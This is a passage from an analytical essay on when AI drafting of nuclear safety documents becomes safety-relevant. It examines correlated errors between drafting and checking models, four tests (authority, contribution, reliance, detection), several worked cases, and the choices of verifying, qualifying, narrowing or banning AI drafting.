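The calculation so far assumes that the drafting and checking models make unrelated mistakes, but they can share many causes of error. They may be the same model, receive the same passages from the same search software, or follow the same mistaken guidance. Even models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text. A checking model trained on other plants' applications could miss the false sentence about control-rod loads, because those applications contain almost the same words.

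The test-equipment example in the NRC's draft handbook shows how a shared cause makes several errors more likely to occur together. A technician uses one piece of equipment to check three setpoints and has a 1% chance of setting it up wrongly, which would spoil all three settings. In the simplest version, the technician adjusts the first setpoint without suspicion, but has a 90% chance of becoming suspicious when the second also needs adjusting. The chance that all three end up wrong is therefore 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If each setting had an independent 1% chance of error, the chance would be one in a million.

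The technician in this example avoids most mistakes because something unexpected prompts another look. When one model drafts a requirement and the same model checks it from the same sources, the check may agree with the draft and give nobody a reason to look again. Using separate models and sources makes an unexpected result more likely. Aviation engineers ask for similar separation when they use one code generator to check another. But the handbook's formulas describe people, so choosing a level of dependence for two language models would be guesswork.

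A checking model is also a verification tool, so it needs its own qualification if people rely on its result, especially if they drop another check because of it. It is easier to qualify than a drafting AI in one respect, because engineers can plant errors in documents and count how many it finds. If it finds all of 299 planted errors, they can claim with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1% of errors of that kind.

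However, the planted errors have to resemble the drafting AI's own. If engineers invent them, the test measures how well the checking model finds human mistakes. The drafting AI's mistakes may be much harder for a similar model to find, because both models rate them as plausible. A better test would use errors people have found in earlier AI drafts, plus some deliberate omissions.

### AI at the applicant and at the regulator

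A regulator's review is the last check on a safety analysis report, and the NRC has begun to use AI in it. Basia Sall, the agency's chief data officer and deputy chief AI officer, said that AI is shortening reviews while the agency tests how far automated tools can improve its work (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). Some companies draft their applications with AI, so language models could be used both to write an application and to review it.

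*AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026), a presentation from Argonne National Laboratory, goes further and suggests AI agents as intermediaries between the applicant and the regulator. An analysis of more than 1,200 documents found that 95% of exchanges between the two raised no issue that could block the application, and the agents would resolve those exchanges. Dave compares a projected 15 months and $28 million with an application by the reactor developer NuScale that took seven years and cost $500 million.

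If the projection is roughly right, the savings would be large, and reviewers could spend more time on difficult questions. But the 95% figure comes from hindsight, and an agent has to judge whether an exchange is routine before it takes place. If 5% of exchanges involve a blocking issue and the agent wrongly treats a tenth of those as routine, it will miss a problem that could have stopped the application in one exchange out of 200.

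The regulator's check can also lose its value if the applicant and the regulator use similar models. Suppose an applicant's AI draft contains four errors, and the applicant has a model check it before submission. If the model finds 90% of errors on average and the applicant corrects them, an average of 0.4 remain. If the regulator then runs the same model with the same guidance, it may find few or none of the remaining errors, because the applicant has already removed those the model can detect. It may still find some, since a model's output varies from run to run. An independent reviewer with the same miss rate would reduce the average from 0.4 to 0.04.

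The applicant has done nothing wrong in this example, and the submitted document is better than it would have been without the check. But the regulator may take a clean result as independent confirmation and spend less time on its own review. To guard against this, the regulator could use a different model, obtain source documents directly and recalculate some setpoints with conventional software. It could also have people review a sample of sections without seeing the AI's results.

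People's ability to do that work may also change. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper from the Halden research project in Norway, Bye (2026) asks whether a generation that has only monitored and reviewed, and never written, will still be able to review. Bye also warns that false assumptions in AI-assisted design could leave hidden faults for a plant's operators to handle, and asks whether new common causes of failure might appear. If engineers and regulators learn their trade from AI drafts, a gap in the AI's knowledge could eventually become a gap in theirs. Their miss rates would then rise together, and adding another reviewer with the same training would help little.

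### What the count leaves out

The calculation treats all errors as equal, but their effects differ. A wrong room number in a test procedure may delay a technician by ten minutes. Writing "all" instead of "at least two" in the pressure trip's requirement can make the trip about ten thousand times more likely to fail. An AI draft with four errors could be more dangerous than a human draft with 12 if two of the four can disable the trip and only one of the 12 can. A company should therefore apply the break-even condition separately to the statements that could defeat a safety function. Errors in these statements are rare, so the company would need far more drafts to estimate their rates.

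The figures also cannot be used directly to calculate the trip's reliability. IEC 61508 sets numerical limits for random hardware failures but does not assign probabilities to systematic faults, such as a wrong word in a requirement. To control those faults, it relies on working methods that become stricter as the safety integrity level rises.

With the correct requirement, the trip fails about 4 times in a million because of dead transmitters. If there were one chance in a thousand that the requirement was written with "all", that would add about 39 failures in a million, roughly ten times the hardware figure. But a company would have little evidence for the one in a thousand, and a small change in that guess would affect the total more than years of careful work on the transmitters. The break-even condition is less sensitive to mistaken assumptions because it compares two ways of producing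 the same document, so an error that affects both equally cancels out.

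## Tests for when drafting becomes part of a safety function

Counting errors shows how much harm a drafting AI could do. A company also has to decide when to treat the AI as part of a safety function, and "part of" has two meanings.

### Components and tools

A pressure transmitter performs part of a reactor trip's safety function, because the trip cannot work without it. The program that engineers used to calculate the setpoint supports the case that the trip is safe. They could delete the program after construction, and the trip would work exactly as before. But if the program turned out to have a fault, nobody would have good reason to believe that the trip acts early enough.

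The U.S. Department of Energy's *Quality Assurance* (2011), an order for the department's own nuclear sites, divided safety software into classes. One class was software that performs a safety function within plant equipment. Another was software for designing and analysing nuclear facilities, which the department described as "not part of" the equipment but as helping to ensure a proper hazard analysis. A model that drafts a hazard analysis would fit the analysis class fairly well.

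The department dropped these classes in *Quality Assurance* (2024). Under the current version, *Quality Assurance* (2026), safety software includes at least any software cited in an approved safety or hazard analysis, and the responsible organisation can add more. Engineers normally cite the program that calculated the peak pressure, but not the word processor. If they don't cite the AI that drafted the analysis, the AI does not count as safety software unless the organisation adds it. A company that cites its model therefore takes on more work than one that does not.

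For companies that the NRC regulates, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 21.3 Definitions* includes safety-related design, analysis, testing and consulting services in the term "basic component", as well as hardware. A consultant's setpoint calculation is therefore a basic component even though it is only a document, and it remains one if the consultant drafts it with AI. It is less clear how the definition applies to a model that a plant's own engineers use, because the vendor sells them software, not an analysis.

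The EU's AI Act uses the term "safety component" more narrowly. Its 2026 amendment explains that an AI system does not fulfil a safety function merely because it operates within a regulated product.

A drafting AI can be safety-relevant even though it cannot act on equipment and so is never a component in the way a transmitter is. It is safety-relevant if the case for safety depends on its output enough to call for some assurance.

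### Four tests

Four questions could decide whether a drafting AI is safety-relevant:

- Authority: does the AI decide or act?
- Contribution: could an error by the AI reach the safety function at all?
- Reliance: has anyone dropped, shortened or automated a check because the AI is there?
- Detection: would the existing checks fail to catch a serious error with the confidence that the safety case needs?

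The authority test is whether the AI decides or acts. It comes from exclusion by consequence and is the easiest test to apply. But an AI that only drafts does neither by definition, so the answer is "no" whether it writes a canteen menu or the requirement for a reactor trip.

To apply the contribution test, engineers assume that every later check fails and ask whether an error could then disable the safety function. This separates drafting a menu from drafting a safety requirement, but textbooks and search engines also meet the test. A misprint in a textbook formula can end up in a setpoint, and a search engine can rank an outdated standard above the current one. Nobody qualifies either, for sensible reasons. Thousands of readers have used the same textbook page, and the publisher prints corrections. A search engine sends the engineer to a document that the engineer still has to read. Both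 reasons concern the chance that somebody catches the error, and the contribution test ignores that chance.

The reliance test is adapted from aviation, where a team that drops one check does not have to qualify the tool if the team verifies the tool's output in another way.

Aviation teams can apply the test because DO-178C lists the processes they must carry out. Other industries may have no such list for documents. A Southwest Research Institute review for the NRC, described in Nuclear Engineering International, found 71 regulatory guides with possible gaps concerning AI. Most NRC requirements specify that an action must be completed but not what role people play in it. A company could let a model do the reading that an engineer used to do without breaking any of those requirements, and no record would show a missing check. Some radiation safety guides do imply that only certified professionals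 may perform certain tasks, but they leave open whether a professional who signs a report written by a model has performed the task.

Detection comes closest to what matters, but it needs numbers that few companies have:

share of errors reviewers must catch = 1 − (tolerable rate after review / error rate in drafts)

Suppose one draft in 100 contains a serious error and the company can tolerate one in 10,000 after review. Reviewers must then catch 99% of the errors. To show this with 95% confidence, they would have to find 299 planted errors without missing one. A 90% target would require only 29. The tolerable rate is also hard to justify, because IEC 61508 sets no numerical limit for wrong words in a requirement and each company would have to choose its own.

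### Six hard cases

In this table, "yes" means that the test treats the AI as safety-relevant.

| Case | Authority | Contribution | Reliance | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A grammar correction deletes "not" | No | Yes | No, unless the AI replaced a proofreader | Yes, if no technical check follows |
| The AI drafts an emergency procedure that operators follow line by line | No | Yes | Yes, if fewer people now work through the steps | Yes, for errors that no analysis or exercise would expose |
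| An assistant answers a question about a technical rule | No | Yes, if someone acts on the answer | Yes, if staff no longer read the source | Yes, if nobody opens the source |
| An engineer reads a summary in place of the full report | No | Yes | Yes, if someone used to read the report | Yes |
| An engineer throws the draft away and writes a new one | No | Not through its text | No | Usually no |
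| Reviewers read less closely in the second year | No | Yes | Not on paper | Yes, once they catch too few errors |

### A deleted "not"

Suppose a transmitter cannot signal a trip while it is being tested and, under the test procedure, technicians "must not test a transmitter while another is out of service". With one transmitter out, the trip needs two of the other three. If each of those has a 1% chance of being dead, the trip fails about 3 times in 10,000. Then an AI deletes "not" while tidying the paragraph, and the technicians test a second transmitter while the first is out. The trip now needs both of the remaining two and fails about 2 times in 100, nearly 70 times as often.

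The danger depends mostly on when the AI corrects the text. An engineer who verifies the corrected text against its sources will probably find the mistake, but if an editor uses the AI to polish the procedure after that verification, no technical check follows. Of the four tests, only detection distinguishes these two situations. The remedy takes little work, since the company can correct the grammar before verification or have an engineer check every changed word.

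### Emergency procedures

Operators in an emergency have little time to question a procedure. IEC counts a critical action by an operator as part of the safety-related system, so an emergency procedure affects the plant about as directly as a document can. If the AI writes "open" for a valve that should be closed, the operator may open it. Under the authority test, the drafting is still not part of the safety function, because the operator acted and a manager approved the text.

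That answer is too narrow. If an AI told operators during an emergency which valve to open, most people would say it was taking part in the decision. A drafted procedure can lead to the same action. The important difference is that the company has months to check the procedure before anyone needs it. A test based on detection takes that time into account, unlike a test based on authority.

During those months, crews can try the procedure on a simulator, which is as close as prose comes to running code. But exercises cover only some of the paths through a procedure. Suppose an error matters only when six yes-or-no questions have one particular set of answers, and trainers choose exercises at random. Each exercise has a 1 in 2⁶ chance of exposing the error, so the chance that it survives 40 of them is

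(63/64)⁴⁰ ≈ 53%

Engineers therefore also have to check the rarer paths against the plant's accident analysis.

### An assistant for plant staff

Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, on 18 August 2026 to answer questions from staff at US nuclear plants. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the Nuclear Energy Institute and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations helped to develop and validate it. NIVA has two parts, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. One answers questions in plain language, drawing on NRC guides, industry standards and EPRI reports. The other finds records of relevant events at other plants. Staff tried both in a six-month pilot.

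IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reported that NIVA and a rival product "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations". By the authority test, neither product is part of a safety function.

NIVA searches documents shared across the industry, while Atomic Canyon offers a separate product that connects to a plant's own licensing records and procedures. NIVA can therefore accurately cite a genuine document and still give the wrong answer for a particular plant. Suppose a technician asks how many transmitters may be out of service at full power. NIVA might answer "two", based on general guidance, when the plant's own licence allows only one.

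A drafted requirement normally goes to a colleague and a manager before anyone uses it, but an answer to a question goes straight to the person who asked. Exclusion by consequence depends on a qualified person who can judge the output, and the person who asked may be unable to judge the answer because they did not already know it.

The reliance test is hard to apply to NIVA because searching may serve as a safety check even though no company lists it as one. Atomic Canyon's stated goal is "less time searching", but someone who reads a guide to find one rule may notice the exception printed below it.

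Nuclear Engineering International reports that NIVA's answers include citations that staff can check. The technician will find the error by opening the cited document and comparing it with the plant's licence, but nothing else is likely to catch it. The magazine also writes that earlier work at Diablo Canyon proved the technology could handle nuclear jargon without "dangerous errors", but gives no error rate. EPRI has been more cautious. Austin (2026), in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, warned an NRC symposium that every screenshot in the slides showed unverified output.

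A third part of NIVA, for troubleshooting, was still in development at the launch. Austin lists its use as "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions". It will guide operators step by step through questions about plant systems and suggest what may have failed, again with citations for engineers to check before they touch the equipment. The answer to the authority test would still be "no", because a person turns the valve. But operators would get the advice when equipment was already degraded, and they might have less time to open the sources.

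NIVA's classification therefore depends on how staff use it. Staff who use it to find a document, and then read the document, need little more assurance than they would for a search engine. When they use it to decide what a rule allows or what to do about a failing pump, someone needs to actually check the answer.

### Summaries and discarded drafts

Suppose an engineer reads a two-page AI summary instead of a 300-page report on how transmitters drift. Nobody has read the report, so nobody can notice what the summary omits. The answers to the contribution, reliance and detection tests are all "yes".

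The reliance test gives a different answer at a plant where nobody ever read such reports, because the summary has not replaced anything there. The engineers are probably better informed than before. A new reactor company that uses AI from its first day would never have to answer "yes", because it has no earlier process to drop a check from. The comparison should therefore be with the checks a sound process requires, not with what the company did last year. Aviation avoids this problem because its objectives are the same for every company.

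In the opposite case, an engineer asks the AI for a hazard list, dislikes it, deletes it and writes a new one. None of the AI's text survives, but it may still have influenced the engineer. Siddique argues that a draft frames the problem, which makes hazards outside its categories harder to think of. If the AI arranged its list around equipment failures, the engineer may give less thought to operators' mistakes. Siddique also expects engineers to doubt a hazard that the AI left out, as if the omission were evidence against it. Both ideas rest on research into other kinds of work, and an engineer who rejects a draft has shown at least some independence.

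If a company counted this influence as a contribution, it would have to track every idea an engineer got from a screen. Keeping the discarded list from whoever checks the new one is a lighter precaution and should be enough.

### The second year

In the last case, the model, prompt and written procedure stay the same, but after a year of good drafts, the reviewers spend 90 minutes on a document that used to take them four hours. Qualifying the model would not reveal this change, and the contribution test gives the same result as before. Nobody has formally dropped a check, so the result of the reliance test is "no" unless the company looks at the review hours.

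Both managers and reviewers can cause this decline. Siddique describes a ratchet in which managers see an AI finish a preliminary analysis in minutes and then give people less time to do their own. Some vendors and consultants advertise that they can cut certification effort by 60 to 80 percent. Saving that much on writing alone is hard, so a company that achieves it should find out which checks became shorter.

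The detection test is the only one whose result depends on how attentive the reviewers are, but nothing prompts the company to repeat it. Small samples can also mislead. Suppose reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted errors in the first year and 13 of 20 in the second. Even if they were equally careful in both years, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about one time in eight. A fall in review hours gives a quicker warning, although some reviewers become faster because they have become better.

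### Using the tests together

None of the tests works well alone, but a company can use them in sequence. The contribution test comes first because it quickly rules out most office work. If an error could reach a safety function, engineers should then trace how.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* shows one way to do this. It applies STPA, the hazard analysis method based on unsafe control actions, to a tool that itself analyses hazards. The system under study includes the language model, the software that validates its output, the gate that releases the finished analysis, and the engineer on call. Including the engineer is useful because an inattentive reviewer then counts as a way the system can fail.

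The company should then use detection to decide whether the AI is safety-relevant. Detection is expensive to measure, so the company can use reliance to choose when to measure it again. For example, it could repeat the test when review hours fall, when one person starts doing two people's work, or when a step moves to a different point in the process. The authority test adds nothing while the AI only drafts, but it shows when the AI would become a component and the company would need to meet the requirements for equipment.

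### Restoring full verification

A company with a safety-relevant AI can restore full verification, qualify the tool for one task, narrow the task or forbid it.

Restoring verification means having someone other than the author compare the draft with its sources. For designs at its own sites, the U.S. Department of Energy already requires verification by people who did not do the work, before anyone approves or implements the design. In such cases, a company that restores verification is only doing what it should have been doing already.

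The main drawback is the time required, which varies by document. Suppose an engineer takes 20 hours to write a test procedure and a colleague takes 6 to check it. With an AI draft, the engineer needs only 5 hours, but a thorough check takes 12. The total still falls from 26 hours to 17. For a hazard analysis, the check has to include a second analysis by someone who has not seen the draft. If a conventional analysis takes 100 hours to write and 30 to check, the process with an AI draft might take 20 hours for editing, 90 for the second analysis and 10 for comparing the results. That saves only 10 hours out of 130, though it also gives the plant a second list of hazards.

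These figures are invented, but they suggest that verification is practical when a reviewer can compare a draft with something, and takes a lot of work when the reviewer has to look for omissions. The company also needs to keep reviewers attentive, for instance by planting errors in drafts.

### Qualifying the tool for one task

Qualification makes most sense for documents that a company writes often and in much the same form. The company could then check some of them less thoroughly.

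Showing that no more than 1% of drafts contain an error takes 299 drafts without an error. A plant that writes 100 test procedures a year would need three years to produce that many, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then. The plant could instead have the AI redraft old procedures and compare the results with the approved versions. At two hours per procedure, this would take about 600 hours. If qualifying the AI this way then saved four hours per document, the plant would recover that time after 150 documents. If the model lasted only a year, the plant would save 400 hours, 200 fewer than qualification took.

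Berkeley Lab's *Safety Software Quality Assurance Requirements* tells staff to repeat the tests whenever the software or its environment changes in a way that could alter the software's behaviour. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, people must also use a tool the way it was qualified to be used. This is difficult to enforce when the tool is a chat window that accepts any request.

Specific instructions can improve a tool before anyone tests it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* turned its hazard analysis into 21 principles for what the tool writes and 8 for the system around it. The 21 principles raised the average safety score by about 80% on adversarial test prompts that the researchers had not used to write the principles. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. This result is a good reason to write instructions for particular failures, but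 a large relative improvement does not show that the remaining errors are rare enough to drop a check.

Some tasks are poor candidates for AI drafting however much a company spends. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a nuclear plant can buy an ordinary commercial part for a safety role if somebody verifies its critical characteristics through inspections, tests or analyses, but not if one of those characteristics cannot be verified in the finished part. The rule covers equipment, but the same reasoning applies to drafts. A hazard list is a poor candidate because an engineer cannot verify from the finished list that it is complete, whereas they can verify the pass mark in a finished test procedure.

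### Narrowing the task

A company can also have people write the statements that matter most. For example, the AI might draft the description of the pressure trip while an engineer enters the voting rule, setpoint and operating modes from approved sources. Reviewers could then concentrate on a few lines. In a stricter version, which Siddique calls tool augmentation, people do all the safety reasoning and the AI handles formatting, templates and cross-references to standards.

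This works only if the model stays within the boundary. A model that reformats a table can drop a row, and one that fills in a template may supply a missing value. Siddique's formulas account for such boundary errors, but a company would have to estimate how often they happen.

Narrowing the model's role may also give up valuable help. A model that only formats a braking requirement would not point out that the stopping distance is physically impossible. The size of the loss depends on the task. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond its abilities. Models have improved since then, so a boundary that is sensible now may be too strict in a year.

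### Forbidding it

A ban on AI drafting is simple and needs no measurements, but its harm is easy to overlook because nobody records the errors that an AI would have prevented. Suppose that, after review, human drafts contain an average of 0.6 serious errors per document and AI drafts contain 0.4. A company that writes 500 such documents a year would then have 100 more serious errors a year if it banned AI drafting.

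A ban would also lose time. NuScale, a reactor developer, is deploying AI tools that could cut search times by up to 80%, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If engineers spend a quarter of their week looking for information, an 80% cut would free a fifth of the week. Axios reports that the nuclear industry is short of engineers, so those hours could go into independent checks that companies struggle to staff. Engineers might also ignore a ban and paste in AI text without telling anyone, so reviewers would not know what to look for.

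A ban is easiest to defend when a company writes the document only once, omissions would be dangerous, and nobody is available to do a separate analysis. A hazard list for a new type of reactor could meet all these conditions. Even then, the company only needs to forbid the AI from writing the first draft. Once the engineers have written their own list, they can ask the AI what is missing. If it finds nothing, they still have the list they wrote.
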